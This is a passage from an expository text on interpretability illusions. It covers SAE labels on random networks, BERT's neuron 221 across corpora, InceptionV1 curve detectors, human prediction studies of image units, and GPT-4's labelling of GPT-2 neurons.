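| intelligence | 77 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| personality | 109 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| something else | 310 | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| none | 114 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Most people had given the word their own meaning and answered consistently with it. Those who took it to mean intelligence had in effect filled in the same questionnaire twice.

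In a second, less ambiguous study, Arias et al. asked 548 people how accurately seven invented adjectives, such as "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, compared with 0.91 for seven real adjectives about extraversion. A single-factor model fitted the invented words better than the real ones, with an RMSEA (an error measure that is 0 for a perfect fit) of 0.019 compared with 0.145.

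Arias et al. explain this by habits of answering. About 41% of people stayed close to "very inaccurate" throughout, 8% stayed near the middle of the scale, and the rest spread their answers. A simple example shows how such a mixture imitates a trait. Suppose half the respondents give every word a 1, and the other half choose numbers from 1 to 5 at random. The two halves have averages of 1 and 3, so any two items have a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 × (3 − 1)² = 1. Each item has a variance of 2, half of it from the difference between the groups and half from the random choices. Every pair of items therefore correlates at 0.5, and for seven items

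alpha = (7 × 0.5) / (1 + 6 × 0.5) = 0.875

Nobody in the example has more or less of anything called "cethonit", but the scale looks reliable and a single factor fits it.

A comparison with another model showed that the structure in the answers about invented adjectives didn't come from a trait. Arias et al. compared the one-factor model with a model of three separate groups of people, using BIC, a score that penalises complexity and is better when lower. For the invented words, the three-group model's BIC was lower by 7,701 to 8,749. For extraversion, the one-factor model's was lower by 10,063 to 10,464. Factor analysis found no factor in seven meaningful statements chosen for having almost nothing to do with each other. So the method can find no factor, but it still found one for the invented words.

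### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

A language model with random weights has learned nothing, which makes it a natural negative control for the labels of SAE latents. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on several versions of Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Besides the trained models, they used:

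- the models as they were before any training;
- models in which they had replaced all the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- models in which they had done this but kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token at the input;
- a noise control, which was the trained model with fresh random numbers in place of the embedding every time a token appeared.

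For each SAE, they sampled 100 latents and had the language model Llama 3.1 70B write a label for each. They then gave Llama passages with some tokens marked and had it predict, from the label alone, whether the latent fired on those tokens. The score is the probability that Llama ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

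In the largest model, the results for trained and random networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random networks was clearer in the smallest models. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Heap and colleagues also print two randomly chosen latents from every fourth layer of the largest model. The table gives averages over the ten latents from layers 0 to 16 for each network. These samples are too small to determine whether the trained network has slightly better labels, but they show what kind of latents were scored.

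| Network | Average score, layers 0 to 16 | Average token entropy, layers 12 and 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Noise control | 0.51 | 0.57 |

Token entropy measures how widely a latent's activation is spread over different tokens in its top examples. It is zero if all the activation falls on one token. Token entropy increased in later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random networks, because most latents there responded to only one word or a few.

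The main remaining difference, which the average scores had hidden, was in the latents that responded to many different tokens. In random networks these latents usually had poor labels, but in the trained network some of them had labels that worked. One in layer 20, for example, fired on the beginnings of surnames, with an entropy of 0.64 and a score of 0.90. Heap and colleagues conclude that a high average score does not show that SAEs have found anything of interest in a trained model, though they do not claim that SAEs find nothing of interest there.

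### Why random networks give readable latents

An untrained network still receives text, and text has a lot of structure. Suppose the input x is a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, x = Dz, where most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random table of weights W gives

Wx = W(Dz) = (WD)z

Wx is a sum of the same few items with the same strengths, but along new directions. An SAE trained on Wx can therefore recover z just as it could from x. Real networks also contain non-linear functions, but Heap and colleagues found in small simulations that the outputs of a random two-layer network kept a sparse structure. They leave open whether random networks mostly preserve the sparsity of their input or add to it.

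The noise control fits this account. It keeps all the trained weights and removes only the fixed link between a word and its embedding, and the labels fail. A model with entirely random weights keeps that link, since each word still has one arbitrary embedding. A latent can then fire reliably on "papers" or "Christian" even though the network has learned nothing about either.

So unlike the nine supervisor factors, the labels from random networks need not be illusions. The "papers" latent would probably fire on "papers" again in new text, but it would be a mistake to conclude from this that the network has a concept. The amount of structure in the input also matters when interpreting comparisons between trained and random networks. Heap and colleagues mention work on chess by Karvonen and colleagues, who found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained networks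 than from random ones. A useful chess concept such as a fork (one piece attacking two others) does not correspond to a single symbol in the record of a game, so a random network cannot simply pass it along.

### Random parts inside the dictionary

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a trained language model and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In one version, they fixed each latent's direction at random and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine when each latent fires. In a third, the directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, they report an interpretability score of 0.87 for these baselines and 0.90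 for fully trained SAEs. On a test of editing specific facts, the baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

The third version is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction learned from the data. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so a similarity of 0.6 reflects a great deal of learning. The versions with completely fixed parts are stricter controls.

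Korznikov and colleagues also built a problem with a known answer, as Armstrong had done with his boxes. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time, and gave each SAE the same number of latents as there were features. Some features were common and others very rare. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most common. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 43%.

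When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a closely related design, recovered 3 out of 3,200. Preacher and MacCallum's reply applies here too, since choosing a better method can fix the result. But the two designs had similar aims, and a researcher working on a real model has no list of true features to show which one had failed. Heap and colleagues used TopK for their main experiments, so their readable latents from random networks did not come from an unusually weak design.

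### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time found parts of the salmon's brain whose signal was related to the photographs. The analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes this as a model for a wider problem. It argues that researchers should treat an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate, and test it against explicit alternatives. A simple test applies the same method to B randomised copies of the network and calculates

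p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real network) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The paper tries this on probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained language model BERT distinguished positive from negative film reviews far better than chance. But no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model, although the later layers showed a trend in that direction. This is probably because even random word vectors preserve which words a review contains, and words such as "awful" are often enough to classify it. When the probes predicted parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the random copies.

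A third experiment shows how the choice of control changes the question. It used the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The trained embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in location. Passing them through random layers lowered the figure to about 38%, while the figure after the trained layers was well above that. Compared with guessing, the whole result looks like geographical knowledge in the later layers, whereas compared with random layers that receive the same embeddings, only the part that the trained layers preserve or add can be attributed to them. Either comparison is legitimate, but a researcher has to say which one supports the claim.

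A negative control rules out only the explanations it was built to imitate. Two incompatible labels might fit a latent equally well even if it outperforms every randomised network, just as several rotations fit the same set of correlations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem, because more data and more random copies do not solve it.

The paper also exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to produce hypotheses. This seems right for labels. Someone who guesses a label from twenty top examples does not need to test a hundred random networks until they present the guess as a finding about the model.

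### What a readable label does not prove

One of Heap and colleagues' latents, from layer 16 of the network with random weights and trained embeddings, activates almost entirely on the word "record". Llama's label for it, which mentions documents, collections of data, achievements and the preservation of history, scored 0.97. That score is good evidence only that the label picks out the right tokens.

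- Training produced the latent. The layers between the embeddings and this latent are random.
- The network distinguishes the meanings in the label. A detector for the bare word would have the same top examples, and Llama knew the meanings already.
- The network uses the latent to do anything. Its predictions are very poor, with or without the SAE.
- The label is the only one that fits. "The word 'record'" is shorter and fits at least as well.

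Without a score on further examples, a label is even weaker evidence, because the top examples may have nothing in common except what a resourceful reader can find in them, as with the supervisors. Readable examples don't guarantee a good label either. In a fully random network, the top three examples for one latent were all the word "Stark", in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", but Llama's label was about people or entities that have authority over something.

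"Record" could still be a good label for a similar latent in a trained network, where later layers might well depend on the latent whenever the word appears. But the top examples could be identical in the trained and untrained networks, so evidence for that dependence must come from elsewhere.

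## BERT's neuron 221: a different meaning in each dataset

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) kept the network the same and changed the text, the reverse of the experiments on untrained networks. The network was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. For each sentence, the researchers took the 768 numbers that BERT's last layer produces at a marker placed before the first word. They called each position in this list a neuron, so a neuron here has one activation per sentence, not one per token.

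Among questions from the website Quora, the strongest examples for neuron 221 included ones about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so "song titles" would be an obvious label. Among passages from Wikipedia, the strongest examples all began with an exact date. They were about a football club's stadium plans, a British pilot who rammed a German bomber, and a new contract for the band Queen. In the strongest examples from novels, characters took a document out of a briefcase, a business card out of a pocket, and a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

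Someone who searched only one of these collections would have found a clear label and had no reason to doubt it. A broader label might still cover all three. For example, "contains a proper name" fits all nine sentences, but names are common in all three collections, so the neuron's sensitivity for that label would probably be very low.

### The experiment

To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: 164,246 Quora questions, 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, 203,736 other sentences from Wikipedia, and 198,085 sentences from novels. They picked neurons and directions at random and, for each one, took the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest activations. As a baseline, they drew sets of ten sentences at random.

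Two annotators judged each set. They knew which corpus the sentences came from, but not whether they were top examples or random ones. A pattern could be any shared property, such as similar length or a variant of the phrase "coat of arms". The last column of the table gives the average number of sentences that fitted the pattern, counting only patterns with at least three sentences.

| Set of ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did | Sentences fitting the pattern |
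|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 | 3 | 6.80 |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 | 0 | 6.89 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 | 14 | 5.05 |

A neuron's top examples clearly had more in common than random sentences did, but the pattern they shared often changed with the dataset. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

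Because the samples are small, finding a pattern in 20 of 25 sets is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 59% to 93%. Neurons and random directions differ by about 2 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 20 points, so this experiment could have missed a noticeable difference in how easy they are to label. The gap between either of them and random sentences is far too large to be due to chance.

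The number of neurons used to calculate the average of 2.5 is also unclear. Annotating 25 neurons in all four corpora would produce 100 sets, but the published counts add up to only 25. Either the annotators saw most neurons in only one corpus, or there were fewer than 25 neurons.

### Random directions as a comparison

A random direction works as a negative control for a neuron's label, because nobody expects it to represent anything in particular. Similarly, in factor analysis, Thurstone could rotate the axes and still find names for them.

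Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues had already made this comparison for image networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). In a network that reads handwritten digits, the images with the highest activation along a random direction shared a particular stroke or loop, just as they did for single units. They found the same in AlexNet, which classifies photographs. However, they judged this by looking at rows of images, without blind annotators or a baseline of random images.

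Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) got a very different result with a stricter test in *Network Dissection*. They took images in which people had already marked objects, materials, colours and other concepts, and counted how many of these concepts matched the regions where some unit was most active. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units in one layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. The rotated layer contains the same information, but it matched 80% fewer concepts.

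The two results are compatible. An annotator who reads ten sentences can choose any concept that fits them, whereas Bau and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance and tested each unit over the whole collection. A random direction may do well on the first test but badly on the second. The networks also differ. AlexNet applies a non-linear function to each unit separately, so it may come to use that unit's axis differently from other directions.

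The BERT "neurons" have no such function. They are coordinates of the list of numbers that one layer passes to the next. In theory, these coordinates should be no more meaningful than random directions, although Anthropic's *privileged bases in the transformer residual stream* reports that this is not quite true in practice. The similar rates for neurons and random directions are therefore roughly what we should expect in BERT's last layer, and they tell us little about neurons in the usual sense or about SAE latents.

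### Why each corpus has its own pattern

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest three causes: the corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, sentences that are close together in that space tend to be alike, and annotators sometimes see patterns that are not there.

A map shows how the first two work together. Each sentence is a point on the map, and its activation is how far east it is. Quora questions fill a region in the north, and sentences from novels fill a region in the south. The most easterly questions are all near the eastern edge of the northern region, so they are close together and probably alike, perhaps all about songs. The most easterly sentences from novels are at the eastern edge of the southern region, where the theme may be people taking things out of their pockets. Both groups have high activations and a clear theme, but "east" doesn't mean songs or pockets.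 Another direction, such as north-west, leads to other edges with other themes, which is why random directions also have readable top examples.

There is good evidence that the corpora are separate. Their sentences form distinct clusters in a two-dimensional plot, and a linear classifier can identify a sentence's corpus with high accuracy.

The evidence on neighbouring sentences is weaker. Bolukbasi and colleagues tested whether the top sentences were as close to one another as each was to its ten nearest neighbours. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.026 for directions where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 for the others (p = 0.0004). The difference suggests that local similarity contributes to the patterns. Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that it is the main source, which is hard to justify when both scores are so close to zero.

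The annotators clearly made some errors, since at least one of the two annotators assigned to each set found a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets. On average, a single annotator would have found a pattern in about a third of the random sets, compared with 14% when both had to agree. The six annotators also differed a lot, with averages ranging from 0.56 to 1.6 patterns per set.

Unusual sentences add to the problem, because a sentence far from all the others is likely to be extreme in many directions. The top-ten lists for all 768 neurons on Quora have 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different questions fill them. One question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appears in the lists for 56 neurons, and one about songs similar to a Noel Gallagher track appears in 40. The 1% of questions farthest from the rest take 48% of the places. The "song titles" pattern may therefore reflect which Quora questions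 are unusual more than what neuron 221 represents. Unusual sentences don't fully explain the illusion, though, because it remained when Bolukbasi and colleagues left out the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) instead attributes the BERT result to a subtle form of polysemanticity, in which neuron 221 responds to several unrelated things and the strongest activating examples from each corpus show a different one. This overlaps with the account of Bolukbasi and colleagues, who also think that most directions mix several concepts.

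### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Since top examples in one corpus can mislead, we need to say what it would take for a direction to represent a concept. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a concept such as mathematics could be arranged on the map.

- **Global:** sentences about mathematics become more common as we go east, wherever we start.
- **Dataset-level:** they become more common as we go east among the Quora questions, but not among the sentences from novels.
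- **Local:** they form a cluster somewhere on the map, and no direction leads to more and more of them.

All three can put ten sentences about mathematics at the top of a list. A local concept can do so just because its cluster happens to be at the edge of a corpus. But a global concept may not be apparent from the top examples. If a direction is an equal mixture of ten global concepts, the top ten sentences might contain one example of each and seem to have nothing in common.

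A better test uses the whole range of activations. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each corpus by a neuron's activation, divided them into five equal groups, and counted how often each token occurred in each group. They called a token's relation to the neuron monotonic if its count always rose or always fell from one group to the next. They did this for all 768 neurons and for the 915 tokens that occurred at least 100 times in every corpus, which makes 702,720 pairs. Five counts in random order would be monotonic 1.7% of the time (2 of 120 possible orders).

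We calculated the last column below from the paper's single-corpus figures. It shows the share we would expect if a steady trend in one corpus did not make a trend in another more likely.

| Number of corpora in which the trend is steady | Share of neuron–token pairs | Expected if the corpora were unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| one | 22.7–29.6% | – |
| two | 7.4–10.9% | 6.1–8.2% |
| three | 3.0–4.2% | 1.7–2.2% |
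| all four | 1.9% | 0.5% |

Only 6 to 8% of the trends that are steady in a given corpus are steady in all four. This is stronger evidence for the illusion than the annotations are, because it uses every sentence and doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. It probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, since a token with only 100 occurrences has about 20 in each group, so chance can easily interrupt a weak trend.

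Some global directions seem to exist. The 1.9% is far above chance, since random counts in four unrelated corpora would give less than one in ten million. The 1.7% chance figure applies to only one corpus. The trends also tend to agree in direction, with 1.6% of pairs rising in all four corpora or falling in all four, about 25 times as many as we would expect if the corpora were unrelated. The tokens with the most such trends are mainly grammatical, such as the quotation mark, "can", "is" and "are", although they also include "god". It is less clear that these trends are specific to neurons, because Bolukbasi and colleagues do not report the same test for random directions.

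### Would a mixed corpus solve the problem?

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, studied neurons in GPT-2 and Pythia whose output weights point towards one particular token, such as "go". They give two reasons why the illusion may not apply to these neurons. The neurons probably help to predict the same token in any context, and their top examples came from a mixed corpus, the Pile. All 50 sets of top examples they counted drew on at least two parts of the Pile, and 36 drew on four or more.

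The first reason is stronger because a neuron's output weights are the same whatever text the researcher searches, so they give partly independent support for the label. The second reason helps only when the top examples are mixed. Neo and colleagues acknowledge that the top examples might all come from one kind of text, if the neuron reaches its highest activations only there.

The BERT data suggest that this could happen often. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of corpora, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one corpus had higher activations than any sentence from the other. If we merged those two corpora, the new top ten would all come from the corpus with the higher activations. The labeller would see one consistent theme and have no sign that it was specific to one kind of text. Searching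 each corpus separately would reveal the difference.

This matters less for units that are usually inactive. BERT's neurons almost never have an activation of zero, so every corpus yields ten top examples for every neuron, even if the neuron represents nothing that occurs there. An SAE latent may not fire on a corpus at all, as van der Ben and colleagues found for many latents on Wikipedia text. The labeller then has no examples from which to invent a second meaning. A latent could still fire on different things in different corpora, but the BERT experiment doesn't show how common that is.

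The annotators also had less information than is usual when interpreting language models. They had only one activation per sentence, so they could not see which word had raised it. A marked token would have ruled out many labels, since "song titles" is a poor guess if the activation peaks on "meaning". Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest repeating the work with activations for individual tokens and in earlier layers, which they had checked only informally.

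The case against labelling from a single corpus still holds despite these objections, at least for directions that are active on every input. It is still fair to say that, among Quora questions, neuron 221's top examples are questions about songs. But saying that the neuron represents song titles is a claim about all text, and the Wikipedia passages alone are enough to cast serious doubt on it. The label would have been a much safer description of what activates the neuron if the same pattern had appeared in all four corpora. However, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that testing a label on other corpora can refute it but doesn't settle whether the model uses that direction.

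## Image networks: curve detectors and pictures made to excite a neuron

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) studied ten neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet, a network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. Each neuron in such a layer applies the same weights to every small patch of the image and has a separate activation for each patch. The ten neurons seemed to respond to curves, each at a different angle. That label mostly held up under a long examination, unlike the obvious label for BERT's neuron 221, which failed as soon as researchers looked at other text.

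The researchers examined one neuron, 3b:379, most closely. Many of the images that excite it most are of clocks, so someone who saw only those might reasonably label it "clocks". To find out whether it detects clocks or curves, the researchers needed other kinds of evidence, and they began with artificial images made to excite the neuron.

### Activation maximisation

Activation maximisation makes a picture that excites a neuron instead of searching for one. It starts from random noise and calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats this many times. If x is the list of pixel values, a(x) is the activation and η is a small step size, each step is

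x ← x + η∇a(x)

where ∇a(x) lists the effect of each pixel. On its own, this procedure usually produces fine-grained noise that excites the neuron strongly but looks like nothing, as Olah and colleagues (2017) explain in *Feature Visualization*. Researchers therefore add constraints. They may penalise sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, or require the picture to keep exciting the neuron when they shift or rotate it slightly. This makes the pictures easier to read, but some of what we see in them then comes from the constraints.

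Synthetic pictures can separate what excites a neuron from what merely accompanies it in photographs, and they aren't limited to what a dataset contains. However, they usually show only one extreme case, while a dataset also has moderate and weak ones. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron whose synthetic picture looks like the top of a dog's head, with eyes. When they made several pictures and rewarded differences between them, some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be fur. The photographs that excited the neuron most were consistent with this, and included a spoon with a colour and texture similar to dog fur.

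### Testing the curve label

Every picture that Cammarata and colleagues made for the curve neurons showed a curve, even when they also optimized the pictures to differ from one another. So none of these neurons is likely to respond as strongly to something unrelated to curves. The pictures don't show what makes the neurons fire more weakly.

To find out, the team sampled images at random from every level of 3b:379's activation, including the negative values that ReLU sets to zero. The neuron fired most strongly on clear curves and more weakly on curves that were too flat or at slightly the wrong angle. Values near zero came mostly from straight lines and images without arcs. The most negative values came from curves turned more than 45 degrees from the angle that activates the neuron most. This gradual change is good evidence that the neuron is unlike the invented unit with two meanings,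 whose strong and weak firings had different causes.

Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups corresponded well to different levels of activation, but the neuron also fired on many images where he had seen no curve. The team made pictures of what the contributing neurons in the previous layer respond to, found faint curves in many of them, and concluded that he had missed these curves when sorting the images. That may be right, but the previous layer also has curve detectors, so the pictures could show curves even if those detectors had fired by mistake.

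Most of 3b:379's firings are very weak, and clear curves are a tiny share of them. If we weight each firing by its activation, curves and imperfect curves make up 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They consider the weighted figure a reasonable estimate of how much each kind of image affects the network, but they did not measure that effect.

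They also gave no figure for sensitivity, because labelling errors would make it far too low. Suppose 1,000 of a million patches contain a clear curve and the neuron fires on all of them. If a person mistakenly labels 1% of the other 999,000 patches as curves, that adds 9,990 false curves. The neuron's measured sensitivity would then be 1,000/10,990, or about 9%, although its true sensitivity is 100%.

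Two further tests avoided this problem by controlling the image. In one, the team rotated natural images and recorded each neuron's activation at every angle, called its tuning curve. Each neuron's activation rose and fell in a bell shape around its preferred angle, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started. This is strong evidence against "clocks", since a neuron that detected clocks should keep firing when a clock is rotated.

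In the other test, the team drew artificial curves and varied their angle and radius. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on ImageNet. The neurons responded to a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference, but the angle had to be roughly right. They also responded, less strongly, to straight edges and to corners with one side in the right direction, and the response to a corner grew as the team rounded it. "Curves at about this angle" is therefore a good label for the strong activations but leaves out some of the weaker ones. The label also would not have led us to expect that tiny changes in a curve can move the activation by several standard deviations.

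Finally, the team worked out from the network's weights how it builds curve detectors, which helps explain why those neurons fire when they do. For *Curve Circuits* (2021), they used the same ideas to write the weights of a new network by hand. Its curve neurons respond to drawn curves of different angles and radii roughly as the originals do, so the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the behaviour, at least on drawings.

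The team expected to spend a week on these neurons but spent months. They still say they understood the basics at first glance, so the quick label was right in this case. But they had chosen an unusually easy case, partly because curves are simple to draw and the neurons are only a few layers from the input. Neuron 4a:406, in the next layer, was more confusing. On drawn curves, it looked like a detector of upward-facing curves with odd responses at two other angles. Photographs from the dataset showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle.

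### Can people predict what excites a unit?

Researchers cannot spend months on every unit, so it matters how much people learn from a quick look at a unit's strongest examples. Three studies measured this by having people predict which of two images excites a unit more.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people nine images that strongly excite a unit of InceptionV1 and nine that excite it very little. These images were either synthetic pictures or photographs from ImageNet. People then saw two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and were asked to pick the one that excites the unit more.

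*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people could tell which part of an image matters most for a unit's activation. The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and covered a square in each of two copies, placing one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. People had to pick the copy that excited the unit more.

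Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) returned to pairs of different photographs in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, testing 767 units from nine networks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time in all three studies.

| Task | Participants | Synthetic pictures | Top photographs | No reference images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, InceptionV1 (2020) | 10 | 82% | 92% | close to 50% |
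| Two covered copies, InceptionV1 (2021) | 323, plus two experts | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |
| Two photographs, nine networks (2023) | over 1,900 | lower than for photographs | about 80% | – |

Photographs helped people more than synthetic pictures when they had to choose between two photographs. Borowski and colleagues found an even wider gap in a second experiment with 23 people, who chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% with synthetic pictures. Experts did no better than other people. Photographs had an advantage because the images people chose between were also photographs, taken from the extremes of the activation range, but most people who want to understand an image network care about photographs anyway.

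The results were less encouraging when a square covered part of the image. Always picking the copy that left the main object visible, without considering the unit, would be right 63% of the time. People shown reference images did only about four percentage points better. Synthetic images helped no more than photographs, although they were meant to isolate what makes a unit fire. People can evidently learn to recognise images that excite a unit without learning which part of the image excites it. However, the square had a fixed size and shape, so it may often have hidden the important part imperfectly.

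Zimmermann and colleagues found that newer and larger networks were no easier to predict. The nine networks ranged from 6.8 million parameters (InceptionV1) to 89 million, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. The differences between them were small, and the most modern designs did slightly worse than InceptionV1. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata is more optimistic about newer designs and attributes the apparently mixed neurons in InceptionV1's later layers to its architecture.

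The 80% accuracy also depended on extreme images. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same reference images but had people compare less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply with photographs as references and almost to chance with synthetic pictures. An image at the 99th percentile is still a strong example, although in a collection of 1.28 million images, about 12,800 have higher activations.

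Some decline was inevitable, because the two images differ less in activation. But units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy to predict elsewhere, so a good score on the strongest examples is a poor guide to how well people understand the rest of a unit's range.

### Do synthetic pictures excite a unit in the usual way?

A synthetic picture and a photograph can both strongly excite a unit, but for different reasons. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues checked this for the last layer of InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a known category such as "cat". They made a picture for each category, ran it through the network, and compared the activations in every layer with those from photographs of the same category. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same category score 1 and photographs of different categories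 score 0.

The score was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthetic "cat" was about as similar to photographs of cats as a photograph of a pizza would be. The score rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such pictures do not explain how the network processes natural images, and recommend using them to explore ideas but not to confirm them.

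This result does not apply directly to the curve detectors, because their synthetic pictures came from an early layer, and photographs and drawings supported the same label. Without those other tests, though, the team could not have known that the pictures were representative. Someone who controls a network can also alter it to make its synthetic pictures misleading.

Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that holds however the pictures are made. For neural networks in general, knowing exactly which inputs give a unit its highest and lowest activations, and what those activations are, does not guarantee that we can predict even whether a new input's activation will be closer to the top or the bottom. For example, on inputs from 0 to 1, the functions x and x¹⁰ both have their minimum of 0 at x = 0 and their maximum of 1 at x = 1. At x = 0.8, however, the first is 0.8 and the second is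 about 0.11. The proof does not rule out successful predictions in practice, and a unit may well change as gradually as 3b:379 does.

### Labelling visual units by steering

A more recent method doesn't need example images. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used Gemma 3 and InternVL3, models in which an image network passes its output to a language model. They trained SAEs on the image networks. For each latent, they entered a blank white image, added the latent's direction to the activations at every position, and had the language model describe the image. Changing activations in this way is called steering.

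They compared these labels with ones that the same model wrote from each latent's top five images, with the areas where the latent did not fire hidden. A third method used the top images and steering together. The table gives two of their four scores for a middle layer of each image network:

- **Overlap:** another model marks the part of an image that fits the label. The score is the area where this part and the latent's firing coincide, divided by the total area that they cover.
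- **Ranking:** an image generator draws pictures from the label. The score is the probability that the latent is more active on one of these than on a random photograph.

| Source of the label | Overlap, Gemma 3 | Ranking, Gemma 3 | Overlap, InternVL3 | Ranking, InternVL3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 0.211 | 0.675 | 0.220 | 0.655 |
| Top five images | 0.211 | 0.723 | 0.224 | 0.768 |
| Both | 0.216 | 0.788 | 0.228 | 0.823 |

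Steering provides some information about the latent. In a separate test on 1,000 latents of Gemma 3, steering with random directions of the same length gave an overlap of only 0.15 and a ranking score of 0.44, no better than guessing. But labels from steering alone had a lower ranking score than labels from the top images, and labels from both combined had the highest. The differences in overlap are small, and in a later layer of Gemma 3 steering alone had the highest overlap. Ferrando and colleagues calculated overlap only on the five test images that excited each latent most, so this score doesn't show whether a label fits images that excite the latent less.

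Steering's main advantage is that it can avoid mistakes about context. One latent was labelled as a bird on a branch among blossoms based on its top images, but as a dense cluster of thin branches with berries based on steering. Ferrando and colleagues looked at the 300 latents in Gemma 3 for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. When the labelling model was given whole images with the active areas highlighted, it gave 125 of these latents an animal label although they seemed to respond to the background. Showing only the active areas reduced this number to 23, whereas adding steering to the highlighted images reduced it only to 116. The 300 latents were an extreme selection, so these figures don't show how common the mistake is overall.

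Steering can introduce its own errors, because the label also depends on the language model. When Ferrando and colleagues gave the largest version of Gemma 3 a blank image without steering, it described a stylised bird in flight. Steering and top images are probably most useful as checks on each other. Labels from top images had better ranking scores when steering had produced a similar label for the same latent.

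## GPT-4's labels for GPT-2's neurons, and how labels are scored

When Ferrando and colleagues labelled visual units, one model wrote the labels and others helped to score them. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this division of work in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). They had GPT-4 label all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. These were too many labels to check by hand, so they also needed an automatic score.

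### Predicting activations from a label

The method has three steps.

1. GPT-4 reads five of the passages that excite a neuron most, with the activation of each token, and writes a short label.
2. GPT-4 reads other passages with only the label to go on, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. This step is known as simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

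If aᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i, sᵢ is the predicted activation, and ā and s̄ are their averages, then

score = Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)² )

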